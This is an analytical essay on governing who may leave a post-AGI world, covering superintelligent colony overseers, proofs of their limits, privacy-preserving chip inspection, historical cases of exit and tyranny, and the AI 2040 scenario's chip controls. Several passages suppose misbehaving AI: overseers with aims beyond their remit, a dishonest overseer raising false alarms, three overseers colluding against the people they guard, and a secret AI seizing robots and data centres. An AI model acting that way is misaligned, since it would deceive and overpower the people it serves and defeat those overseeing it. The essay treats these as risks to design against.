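Urgent updates would be faster because nobody would have to vote. If someone on Earth discovered a new way to destroy the universe, a warning could travel to every nightwatchman at the speed of light. It would come too late for a colony where someone had already made the same discovery. Forethought expects this to be rare, since people will probably have learned most of the relevant physics before they leave the solar system.

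Updates would also be open to attack. Anyone who could forge one might control every nightwatchman that received it, so the authorities would have to keep their digital signatures secure for thousands of years. Colonists who disliked a genuine update might try to jam it, and their nightwatchman might not detect the loss.

Eventually the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off. Forethought would have them wait until people had settled every star system they could reach, and ideally until the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies for good, so that a catastrophe in one could not spread to another. Most lives might come after this point, in which case only a small share of people would ever have lived under surveillance. But Forethought admits that nobody would be left to protect the victims of a cruel colony.

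### A bad code and a loss of privacy

Forethought's first worry is lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to change. The code could end moral progress if it forbade too much, and would leave loopholes if it forbade too little. Making it easy to amend would help people correct mistakes but also help a faction weaken it.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* uses an imaginary treaty from 1700 to illustrate the danger of early bargains. England gives the other great powers parts of Canada and receives the whole Milky Way outside Earth. The signatories do not know how much they are giving away, and they cannot speak for people born later. The proposal would therefore let the major powers of the day amend the overseer's duties or retire it by consensus. It would not name the United States and China, because they might not matter a century later.

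Even a good rule may be hard to write. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that "no slavery, no torture" is neither precise nor sufficient. Another thinks a rule against brainwashing would be even harder to define. One of the scenario's creators replies that future AI might be wise enough to solve such problems. If so, the code's meaning would depend on the judgement of AI systems much like the one the code was supposed to restrain.

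The nightwatchman would also take away some privacy. It would have to detect superweapons, departing spacecraft and attempts to disable it, which Forethought thinks might require monitoring every large industrial facility in a star system. Forethought hopes this would avoid the need to watch each person. Enforcement could also be looser for less serious rules, such as tax laws, because some violations would not be catastrophic.

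That hope is less realistic for the ban on astronomical suffering, because the nightwatchman would have to examine running software to protect digital minds. Monitoring large facilities would not be enough at sea either, where the danger might come from a small pathogen laboratory. A floating city near Earth might need more intrusive inspection than a colony too far away to infect anyone.

### One design or many

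A flaw in the nightwatchman could be worse than having no nightwatchman, because it would be more powerful than anyone who might try to correct it. Suppose that each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If 50 colonies share one design, there is a 1% chance that all 50 fail together. If each has its own design and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

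In both cases, the expected number of failed colonies is 0.5. Which is worse depends on how far the damage spreads. If it stays in the colony where it starts, 50 designs are better, because nearly all the colonies will almost certainly survive. If a single failure can destroy everyone, 50 designs are much worse, because they raise the chance of total disaster from 1% to 39%.

Forethought recognises this trade-off but does not settle it. An order might give every colony the same safeguard against vacuum decay, which would spread everywhere, but vary the systems that protect colonists from local oppression.

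It could also put several designs in each colony. Suppose that three independently designed overseers vote on every action and two have to agree. At least two of them are flawed with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If all 50 colonies carried the same three designs, this would also be the chance that they all failed together. Even if each colony had three designs of its own, the chance that at least one colony failed would be only about 1.5%.

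These figures depend on the flaws being independent, which may be unrealistic. The designers would probably use similar chips, training methods and AI assistants. If there were a 0.5% chance that all three designs shared a flaw, voting could not reduce the risk below 0.5%. The three superintelligences might also cooperate against the people they were supposed to protect.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests dividing the work among three systems instead. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the overseer's powers, and a third would carry it out. If the United States and China did not trust a shared overseer, each could build its own and use it to oversee the other's side. But the proposal does not settle what would happen if, for example, the American overseer tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tried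 to block it.

### What anyone could prove about a nightwatchman

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across every civilisation and the whole future, is far below one. Testing could not establish this, because if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate was below one in a billion, the system would have to pass about three billion tests without a failure, each as demanding as governing a real colony.

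They would have to rely on proof instead. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

Engineers can already prove that some programs have a precisely stated property for every possible input, using a mathematical proof that a computer checks. Such a proof might show that a nightwatchman never installs an update without the required signatures, always deletes recordings after checking them, and transmits only alarms from a fixed list. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that nobody has stolen the signing keys.

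A proof that the nightwatchman follows its rule could not show that the rule is right, because nobody has a formal definition of astronomical suffering. Engineers might prove that the nightwatchman stops everything its software classifies as torture, but the software could still fail to recognise a mind in agony. A proof about the software also cannot guarantee that the nightwatchman's sensors cover every cave where someone might build a laboratory.

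It would be harder still to prove that the nightwatchman has no aims beyond its remit. Present AI models consist of enormous numbers of parameters adjusted by training. A proof would first have to express "has no aims beyond its remit" as a property of those parameters, and nobody knows how to do that.

One way around this is to verify only a small program that limits what the AI can do. Forethought quotes Parrack's suggestion that an overseer could combine highly intelligent parts with simple enforcement programs. The intelligent parts might examine everything in the colony, while the small, verified program controlled what information they could send out and which weapons they could use.

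These restrictions could stop the nightwatchman from passing a list of dissidents to a government. But they would not ensure sound judgement, and a dishonest nightwatchman might raise false alarms to stop colonists. They might also prevent it from responding to an attack that its designers had not foreseen. Designers could therefore meet Forethought's condition for the nightwatchman's powers long before they met it for its judgement.

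### Inspection without full access

Similar restrictions could help human inspectors much sooner. *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases* uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that allow appropriate uses of information and prevent inappropriate ones. A smoke detector is a crude example, since it can report a fire without recording conversations.

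Lawfare contrasts such a program with human inspectors of secret equipment, who notice and remember things unrelated to their task. Both sides can read the program beforehand, and its designers can make sure that it keeps and transmits nothing unrelated to the inspection. This might reassure colonists who feared, as Iranian officials did, that inspectors would supply a list of targets.

One method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a chip, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The colony and the order might agree on a program that reads the colony's computing records and reports only whether anyone broke the rules. As the program loads, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of it and signs a report containing the fingerprint with a secret key from the manufacturer. Both sides can check the fingerprint against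 the agreed program. The chip encrypts the data in its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it.

By 2026 this worked in small trials between willing partners. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes two uses of software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, one involving social media algorithms and the other the British government's AI safety institute. In the 2024 British trial, the institute and Anthropic used an old public model and public data, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

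A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as a way to keep companies from learning the questions in advance. The test ran on Google's cloud service. The American government's AI standards centre has also agreed to work with OpenMined on such methods, but NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes the work as research.

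Inspecting a colony that might cheat is much harder than testing a model whose owner wants the test to succeed. Gloria Z explains that inspectors would have to confirm that the colony's declarations were accurate and complete, and that the declared work obeyed the rules. A signed report can show which program is running, but someone still has to read the program to see whether it permits forbidden work.

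Missing information is the greater difficulty. A machine can run an approved program in one protected area and a forbidden one in another, and the first program cannot detect the second. Gloria Z calculates that hiding even a small share of a large data centre's chips could be enough to train a forbidden model within months. Inspectors could compare the declarations with electricity use and network traffic, or repeat randomly chosen calculations and check that the results match.

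They would also have to trust the chips. Outsiders cannot fully check how manufacturers make them, and anyone with access to a manufacturer's keys might forge the signed reports. Gloria Z considers the lack of ways to audit hardware the biggest problem. Colonists would also have the chips in hand and years to tamper with them. Even perfect chips would not detect a pathogen growing in a tank next door, so privacy-preserving inspection of computers could replace only some of the visits.

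### The fifty thousand at sea and on Mars

The floating city would not need a superintelligent overseer, because the order's ships could reach it within days. Its charter could guarantee the colonists their own constitution, courts and schools. In return, the order could meter the city's electricity and enter any building that contained DNA synthesis equipment or more than a certain number of AI chips.

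The farmers would own neither kind of equipment and might see an inspector once or twice a year. Inspectors would have to check their barns, because an outsider could rent one to house such equipment. The political dissenters could hire their own experts to read the inspection software before it ran. The twenty who want an uninspected laboratory could have a laboratory, but it would be inspected like any other.

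A few days might still be too long if someone was about to release a pathogen. The order could require laboratory machines to shut down whenever their sensors failed, so that safety did not depend on a ship arriving in time. The colonists might eventually learn to bypass the shutdown, but inspectors could check for tampering on each visit.

If colonists on Mars expelled the order's inspectors, the order could not count on sending replacements soon. An overseer based there would be more useful, but it would not need the unchallengeable power of Forethought's nightwatchman. If it found a suspicious laboratory, it could cut off the laboratory's electricity and send the evidence to one judge on Mars and another on Earth, who could both answer the same day. It should have no control over the air supply, because a mistake with it could kill everyone.

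The authorities could also spread out the departures. Fifty ships carrying 100 people each would take 5,000 people at each launch window, and the tenth and last group would leave nineteen and a half years after the first. If settlers in the first towns hid a laboratory, the authorities could stop sending people and equipment. But most applicants would wait years because of what other people might do, and some would be too old to go when their turn came.

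A limit on Martian industry would need constant monitoring, because a colony that doubled its industry every year would have about four and a half times as much by the next launch window. Meters on power plants could track this growth between visits. The limit could rise as the order learned what the colonists did with their machines and improved its own defences.

Mars would also be a safer place than another star to try out different overseers. A failed overseer could do terrible harm to the people living with it, but the order would have a chance to intervene and correct the design before anyone sent it further. These trials would make the first Martians test subjects, so they should know this before they leave and have guaranteed passage home.

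The Martian settlers' children would not have agreed to the rules or the overseer. A charter could let Martians vote to retire the overseer, but a majority might then use that right to free a dangerous laboratory. If the vote also needed Earth's consent, officials there could keep the overseer in place long after it had stopped being necessary. The Martians would have more protection if the overseer's powers expired on a fixed date unless both Mars and Earth renewed them, but anyone planning a forbidden project would then know how long to wait.

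## What is lost when nobody can leave

If officials on Earth could keep an overseer running on Mars indefinitely, they could probably do the same on Earth. A system of oversight that covers everyone might prevent every pandemic and still become cruel, and the people under it would then have nowhere to flee and no better society to compare it with. Some writers fear this as much as the catastrophes that universal oversight would prevent.

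### Totalitarian regimes and their neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan examines how long totalitarian regimes last in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. In an early extract on Econlib (2005), he begins by noting that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its citizens return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether such regimes always fade quickly or the world was lucky.

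His answer is that a totalitarian party needs new leaders who still believe in it if it is to last. But as long as freer countries exist, those future leaders have to learn about them, because a regime that ignores its rivals will fall dangerously behind, and what they learn tends to demoralise them. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and no foreign prosperity to explain away. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that better lie detectors could help a regime exclude anyone who isn't a true believer, and that longer lives for dictators would make succession rarer.

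Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he worries that exaggerated fears of disaster will become the excuse for creating one. 80,000 Hours considers perpetual totalitarianism much less likely and thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk.

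Caplan calls his figure a guess, and the historical evidence for it comes from a handful of regimes. North Korea fits the theory badly. Its rulers have twice passed power from father to son, despite having a far richer and freer neighbor that speaks the same language, and they did it by keeping most of their people away from outside news. Herb Kahler, a reader of the 2005 extract, also points out that despots use foreign enemies to justify extraordinary powers, and a world ruler would have no foreign enemies.

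The argument also depends on how dangerous the world would be without universal oversight. In 2008 nuclear war was the only threat in the book that made Caplan hesitate, and AI worried him no more than air travel did. Anyone who shares that view has little reason to accept universal oversight, but someone who expects pathogens to become cheap to make could agree with everything Caplan writes about dictators and still want such oversight.

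### Refuge in a divided Europe

Some historians think political division had benefits beyond shortening tyrannies. In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones argued that Europe benefited from being divided into competing states, because a ruler who robbed or persecuted useful people could lose them to a neighbour. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) traces Europe's later growth and freedom to the failure of every attempt to rebuild an empire on the Roman scale. In China, by contrast, one dynasty after another reunited the country.

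Many dissenters survived by crossing a border, and some sent their work across one. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, he had his last book printed in Leiden, in the Dutch Republic. John Locke spent much of the 1680s in exile in the same country. Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685 and forbade ordinary Protestants to emigrate, but at least 150,000 left anyway and took their skills to his rivals.

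The legal scholar Ilya Somin applies similar reasoning to the present in *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*. Competition rewards states that find better policies, as it rewarded Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. A world government would face no such competition, and it might also organise its member states into a cartel to stop them competing with one another.

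However, India and Southeast Asia were also divided for long periods and did not industrialise first, so division cannot fully explain why Europe did. The more serious objection is that rivalry between European states brought frequent wars and helped to drive the conquest of other continents. The Thirty Years' War alone may have killed a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. Europe recovered because no ruler had a weapon that could kill everyone, but rival states after AGI might have several such weapons.

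These escapes also show that a refuge has to be strong enough to refuse to hand people over. Galileo's publisher was safe because the Dutch Republic had an army and a navy and took no orders from Rome. A farming community that exists by permission could not protect a fugitive if the common order demanded her return. A community strong enough to refuse that demand would be valuable under a tyranny, but it could also turn away inspectors, which would make it dangerous even under a decent government.

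Distance creates a similar problem, because a refuge that is easy for people to escape to is also easy for the order to reach. A colony at another star might preserve a free way of life, but it would be no use to most people trying to escape Earth. A floating city could take in refugees within days, but the order's ships could get there just as quickly.

### Exit and protest in East Germany

East Germany was a test case for two opposing predictions about letting people leave freely. One is that it relieves pressure on a government because discontented people go away, and the other is that it undermines the government.

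Until August 1961 East Germans could leave by crossing into West Berlin, and nearly three million went west. Apart from an uprising in June 1953, which Soviet tanks crushed, the country had little mass protest, partly because many potential opponents had gone. This fits the first prediction. But the loss of workers damaged the economy so badly that the government built the Wall, which fits the second. Between 1950 and 1989 the population fell from 18.4 million to 16.4 million, according to *Leaving Socialism Behind* (2025).

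Protest did not quickly revive after the border closed, because the police suppressed it. The East German government also got rid of some critics by letting them leave. It stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour in the West in 1976, and over the years it released more than 30,000 political prisoners in return for West German money. Lowenstein (2025) gives Cuba as another example of a regime that has tolerated some emigration to weaken unrest.

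In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. About 344,000 people, roughly 2% of the population, left East Germany that year. The demonstrations at home did not shrink as people left, which shows that departures do not always weaken protest. About 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, and the security forces held back. The Wall opened a month later, and within a year East Germany no longer existed. According to the publisher's description of Pfaff (2006), *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, many specialists had failed to see how unstable the regime was.

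Hirschman (1993) reconsidered his theory after these events in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, had pointed out that the events contradicted the theory insofar as it treated exit and voice as rivals. Hirschman accepted that emigration and protest had brought down the regime together.

Leaving is usually a private decision, but in 1989 East Germans left in crowds, gathering in the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague and travelling on special trains. Most East Germans could watch them go on West German television. People who did not want to leave could see that the state was losing control and that many others were as unhappy as they were. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean they would stay despite disliking the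 place, or that the authorities would not get rid of them.

Both predictions therefore came true in East Germany. In the 1950s people left steadily by an open route, so each day's departures drew little attention. In 1989 they left suddenly, after 28 years behind a wall and at a time when the government could no longer count on Soviet tanks. A society that wants to use exit to keep the peace would probably do better to allow steady departures from the start than to forbid them for decades and then give way.

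East Germany was also unusually vulnerable because its neighbour was richer, shared its language and treated its people as citizens from the day they arrived. A common order covering the whole world would have no such neighbour. It would have to lose 160 million of its eight billion people to match the share that left East Germany in 1989, so it could easily survive the loss of fifty thousand.

A more likely cost is that the people who stay lose their best critics. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany between 1848 and 1933, examines the million or more Germans who left for the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. A one-standard-deviation increase in emigration during that period was associated with a 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviation rise in the later Nazi vote. Much else happened in those 80 years, so the link may not be causal. But earlier and later waves of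 emigration, when people left mainly for economic reasons, had no comparable political effect.

### Whether a ban turns leavers into rebels

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, shows when people who cannot leave will organise instead. A government and its citizens share a benefit worth 1. If the citizens leave, they get *a* and the government gets *b*. These add up to less than 1, so there is something to gain from staying. Unorganised citizens can only accept or reject the government's offer, so it offers them *a*, just enough to keep them. If they pay a cost *w* to organise, they can bargain for half of the gain from staying as well. Organising is worthwhile when

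w < (1 − a − b)/2

People gain less by organising when they have better prospects elsewhere. In the table, *b* is 0.2. The cost of organising is 0.3 in every row except the last, where repression has raised it to 0.5.

| Situation | Do citizens organise? | Citizens' result | Government's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is worth 0.5 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaving is worth 0.35 | No | 0.35 | 0.65 |
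| The government bans leaving | Yes | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.6 |
| It bans leaving and represses protest | No | 0 | 1 |

In this example, a ban turns would-be leavers into an opposition. The government gains from the ban if leaving was worth 0.5 to its citizens but loses if it was worth 0.35, because it must now bargain with them. Either way, it gains most by combining the ban with repression. Gehlbach reaches the same general conclusion, that leaders always have an incentive to suppress voice but not always to block exit. The model leaves out differences between citizens, so it cannot show a government letting its angriest opponents go and keeping everyone else.

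Tietzel and Weber (1994) argue in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall* that Eastern European governments could not have suppressed opposition effectively without banning exit. One likely reason is that people who can flee are harder to frighten. A ban can help the police silence opponents as long as the police are willing to act, but it can also create opponents. In Leipzig, people who wanted to emigrate were among the first to demonstrate.

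Some people have used voice to leave. Hirschman cites the historian Rebecca Scott's work on Cuba, where an 1880 law gave slave owners duties towards the people they held. A substantial number of slaves, helped by abolitionists, won their freedom by bringing charges against owners who broke the law. A common order that refused to let a group leave could likewise allow it to challenge the refusal in court, so that the group could do more than protest.

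Automation would weaken the citizens' position in Gehlbach's model. If machines did most of the work, a government might lose little when people left, and *b* could rise to 0.7. Citizens who were forbidden to leave could then gain at most 0.15 by organising, before subtracting the effort of organising. But if they were free to leave and could get 0.25 elsewhere, the government would have to offer them at least that. A right to leave might therefore matter more after AGI than it did in East Germany, if people had somewhere good to go.

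### A federation whose rules thin out

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), hope to keep many of the benefits of exit without dividing the world into enemies. They argue that markets and democracy can govern even a far future in which humans and AIs have settled much of the reachable universe. They imagine "a vast hierarchy of federated levels", each with weaker requirements than the smaller ones inside it. Some planets would govern themselves with little outside input, and large regions would share only the constitutional rules needed to deal with one another peacefully. A settler could escape a town's strict rules, or even a planet's looser ones, and still belong to the federation.

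Goldstein and Salib expect democracy to become more valuable in such a future. Voters don't need to know the best policy as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove those responsible. The power to remove leaders matters more if dictators can live for centuries. A population of enhanced humans and many kinds of AI would also disagree about more things, so it would have a greater need for ways to compromise.

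Some writers doubt that a group could protect its beliefs from criticism forever by withdrawing. In their example, a moral visionary who retreats to the desert may die there, while an evangelist who goes out to preach risks being persuaded by someone else. Because isolation is hard to survive, they expect open exchange to win in the long run. But automated factories could make isolation much easier. With enough robots, a visionary might live comfortably in the desert, along with followers who are not free to leave.

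Goldstein and Salib are least convincing on externalities, the harms people impose on others who have no say. They expect AI to make these harms easier to measure, tax and bargain over. They also consider it speculative that the harms will grow as the population does, because local harms would have to reach everyone, and "This is almost never true." A car crash hurts only the people nearby, while a scientific discovery can benefit everyone.

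This is a good reason to leave most matters to small communities, but the common order exists for the rare exceptions. Being able to move to any of a thousand towns doesn't protect a family from a plague that reaches all of them. Goldstein and Salib discuss Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis only as a reason for leaders to fear citizens with cheap weapons and so keep their promises to share wealth. If the hypothesis is true, the widest level of their hierarchy could still have the fewest rules, but it would need the strongest powers to enforce them.

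Goldstein and Salib also worry about grand plans for the future. MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could steer towards a near-best outcome. He defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib compare two strategies. In one, a well-meaning group seizes power and has a 20% chance of reaching 50% of the best possible value. In the other, liberal institutions are certain to reach 45%. The coup yields 10% on average, but only the coup could lead to viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which strategy MacAskill's idea favours, and prefer the institutions that produce the most value on average.

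They have similar doubts about a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend perhaps centuries working out its values before taking irreversible steps such as settling other stars. At 3% annual growth, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, so preventing radical change might require bans on growth and space settlement. Postponing only interstellar departures would take much less power, although someone would still have to stop every ship.

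### When the colony is the tyranny

For someone born in a colony, its rulers may be more dangerous than the government its founders left. The political scientist Julian Waller expects authoritarian rule to be the norm in early space settlements. Waller's *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain* uses "authoritarian" for any system whose residents do not choose their top leaders in competitive elections. Settlements would begin as missions with a chain of command, and many might depend on companies, which are also run from the top down. Settlers could not leave, and dissent would look dangerous in surroundings that the astrobiologist Cockell calls "instantaneously lethal".

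Waller describes several ways a space settlement might be governed. Every resident might have a rank in a military-style hierarchy, or a closed council of senior officers might rule, which he finds most plausible. Or professional groups like medieval guilds might send representatives to negotiate with the leaders. Guilds would give settlers some influence because skilled workers would be scarce in space, but capable robots could make those workers easy to replace.

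His argument applies best to settlements of tens or hundreds of people. He accepts that groups who emigrate for religious or political reasons might found democracies, though he expects them to face similar pressures. A Martian town of fifty thousand could reduce those pressures by building several independent air plants, so that no single group controlled everyone's oxygen.

An isolated community can trap its members even on Earth, where nobody controls the air supply. In the 1970s the American preacher Jim Jones moved about a thousand followers to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana, where armed guards patrolled and Jones's staff held the residents' passports. American consular officials visited several times, but the residents they interviewed denied being held captive. In November 1978 Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, and a small group asked to leave with him. Jones's gunmen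 killed Ryan and four others at a nearby airstrip. More than 900 people, about a third of them children, died in the settlement that day, most of them from poison.

The residents of Jonestown had a legal right to go home, but nobody nearby could enforce it. Okin's objection that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to is even stronger for a colony that outsiders cannot reach.

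### Two errors

An order can err by allowing an exit that proves catastrophic or by building oversight that proves tyrannical. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer reluctantly argues for oversight. He shares Bostrom's fear that weapons of mass destruction will become cheap enough for individuals to obtain. He doubts that governments could identify every dangerous technology in advance, or that defences could keep up with attacks. The only other option he can think of is to monitor everyone, including officials, and he asks readers for a better one.

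Huemer estimates that humanity could have 100 trillion future lives if it lasts another million years. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. But the same calculation applies to the risk of a permanent tyranny that ruins those lives, so a large future is a reason to fear both outcomes.

Suppose that oversight lowers the chance of extinction by *e* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *t*, and that such a tyranny would destroy a share *s* of the future's value. Ignoring its other effects, oversight is worth having if

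e > s × t

If *e* is three percentage points and *t* is five, oversight is worthwhile if tyranny would destroy half the future's value, since 3 is more than 2.5, but not if tyranny would destroy all of it. Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities, but the example shows why people who agree about the danger of pathogens can still disagree about surveillance.

The comparison also assumes the tyranny never ends. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year lasts 100 years on average. If constant surveillance and ageless rulers cut that chance to 0.01%, it lasts 10,000 years on average and has about a 90% chance of surviving its first thousand. Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, would call a tyranny an existential catastrophe if it destroyed almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ended. If it left that potential intact, he would call it a dark age.

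| Error | What could undo it |
|---|---|
| Refusing to let a harmless group go | Letting it go later, if its members are still alive |
| Allowing an exit that leads to a limited disaster | Rebuilding and stricter rules, though nothing brings back the dead |
| Allowing an exit that leads to extinction | Nothing |
| Building oversight that becomes tyrannical | Revolt, disloyal enforcers, a ruler's death or outside help, as long as any of these remains possible |

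Of these errors, only extinction is certain to be permanent. This favours caution about any exit that could kill everyone, especially one to another star, where nobody could arrive in time to correct a mistake. But a tyranny could also become permanent, particularly if AI systems enforced its orders. The outcome in Leipzig depended on security forces holding back, and machines might not. A mistaken refusal to allow an exit can be reversed only while someone can still persuade or replace the people who made it.

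An order that closed the most dangerous exits would therefore need other ways to correct itself. Proof that an overseer cannot exceed its authority would help, if engineers could provide it. Forethought suggests that several democracies should control the first AGI project jointly, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. They would have to renegotiate their temporary agreement after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Each country's voting power would be fixed so that no government could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens.

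Dividing power makes abuse harder but can delay a response to a real threat. Suppose five governments vote independently, and each has a 20% chance of supporting an oppressive measure and a 90% chance of supporting a justified raid on a pathogen laboratory. If all five must agree, the oppressive measure passes 0.03% of the time, but the raid goes ahead only 59% of the time. With a simple majority, the raid goes ahead 99% of the time, but the oppressive measure passes about 6% of the time. The governments could let a majority order an urgent inspection and require unanimity for anything hard to reverse, such as permanently closing a route out.

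## Do published scenarios survive someone leaving?

Anyone who describes a whole post-AGI world has to decide, openly or by default, who may leave it and who watches those who do. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that a plan is more likely to hide difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it as a concrete story. He was discussing how to survive the arrival of superintelligence, but the same applies to exit. A scenario may promise both that anyone can leave and that nobody will ever release a plague, and readers may not notice the conflict until they follow one group that leaves.

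Five questions help to expose it:

1. Who may leave, and with what equipment?
2. Which rules still bind them?
3. Who would notice a breach?
4. Who could stop it in time?
5. Why would the enforcer stay within its limits?

*AI 2040* is the most suitable for close reading because its creators recommend it as a plan and have defended it in public. Max Tegmark's scenarios and Iain M. Banks's novels had other purposes, but they show what happens when a writer gives the enforcer total power or almost none.

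### The hidden project in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the extra decade to make it safe. The story's creators give something like this a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo.

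The deal works by controlling chips. Factories may sell AI chips only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries monitor the data centres that use them. Other countries accept the same rules in return for a share of the benefits. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips. If either government hid the remaining 1.5% and trained a forbidden AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

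One reader doubted the timeline in the version of the story where China cheats, because China's hidden project seems to need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, while an open race would have got there by 2031. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends mainly on computing power. The hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing power for research.

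These 500,000 chips are 0.25% of the world's total but would be 1.5% of the chips in a country that owned a sixth of the world's supply, so the two estimates may be compatible. The creators think inspectors would very probably find a project of that size. They are very confident that no such project exists by 2040, because of better lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy. They would be less sure without those inventions.

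### Fifty thousand people and 1,250 chips

The fifty thousand applicants would be far weaker than the hidden project. If each left with an average person's share of the 200 million chips, together they would have 1,250, or one for every 400 in the hidden project. If progress depended only on the number of chips, work that took the hidden project ten years would take them 4,000 years.

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a breakaway colony could buy more than two and a half million of the chips with one year of its citizens' payments. It would be weak only because nobody could legally sell it that many. The authorities could therefore let it take 1,250 chips but would have to keep control of later sales. One commenter on the scenario believes most AI chips fail after about five years. If so, a colony without a supplier would gradually lose its computing power.

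The creators' confidence about detecting a state's hidden project does not apply to a group of fifty thousand people, whose small hoard of chips would be much harder for inspectors to spot. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the state's project would need 700 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. The group's 1,250 chips would need less than two megawatts, or roughly 7% of the electricity that homes in an American town of fifty thousand use.

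Better algorithms could also make a small hoard of chips dangerous. If the number of chips needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds every year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025, 1,250 chips could do the work of 500,000 after about five and a half years. If regulation slowed progress so that the number only halved every two years, it would take about 17 years.

*AI 2040* tries to slow this progress, but it also requires companies to publish their research, so the fifty thousand could read about each advance. It expects publication to discourage companies from investing in new algorithms, since rivals could copy them. Co-creator Romeo Dean has conceded that regulators would have to do the essential part of slowing progress.

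Even then, the protection would not last indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries that distrust each other can no longer rely on such a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The plan aims to make superintelligence safe before this happens, and it can cope with small groups partly because it is temporary.

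A small AI project might not need to build its own industry either. In the same discussion, a reader points out that *AI 2040* fills the world with data centres, robots and drones. If somebody secretly built an AI smarter than any other, it could help them take over some of this equipment. Kokotajlo argues that with so many chips in the open, a secret project with 100,000 of them would gain little advantage, whereas it might gain a great deal in a world that had dismantled its computers. Both arguments seem right. Having many chips in the open makes a secret project less likely to pull ahead, but leaves more equipment for it to seize if it does.

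Chip controls offer little protection against the twenty people who want an uninspected laboratory. The scenario also includes monitoring of industrial zones and a ban on releasing advanced models that anyone could run privately. A reader warned that terrorists would engineer pandemics without that ban. The AI Futures Project agreed that they probably would eventually, but suggested that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. The plan would have to rely on those defences against a breakaway colony that already had a capable model and a DNA synthesis machine.

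### What restrains the two governments

The deal's main sanction is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would be able to destroy the other's data centres, and American companies would build some of theirs in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons. This gives both governments a strong reason not to cheat. A floating city with 1,250 chips would have little such reason because it has no large data centres to lose, so somebody would have to send ships to enforce the deal there.

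The two governments might disagree about sending them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project plan, complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release, and American regulators want to ban it. The president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, a practice becomes illegal when most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. If China thought the floating city was breeding pathogens and the United States thought it was making medicine, the two leaders would have to bargain in the same way over whether anyone boarded it.

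Kokotajlo replies that his team debated how much structure to impose, and that governments muddling through case by case would still be an improvement on the present. He invites critics to propose something better. This is a reasonable defence of the deal as a way to slow AI, since each government could punish the other. A small community has no comparable way to defend itself, so it would need written rules more than the governments would.

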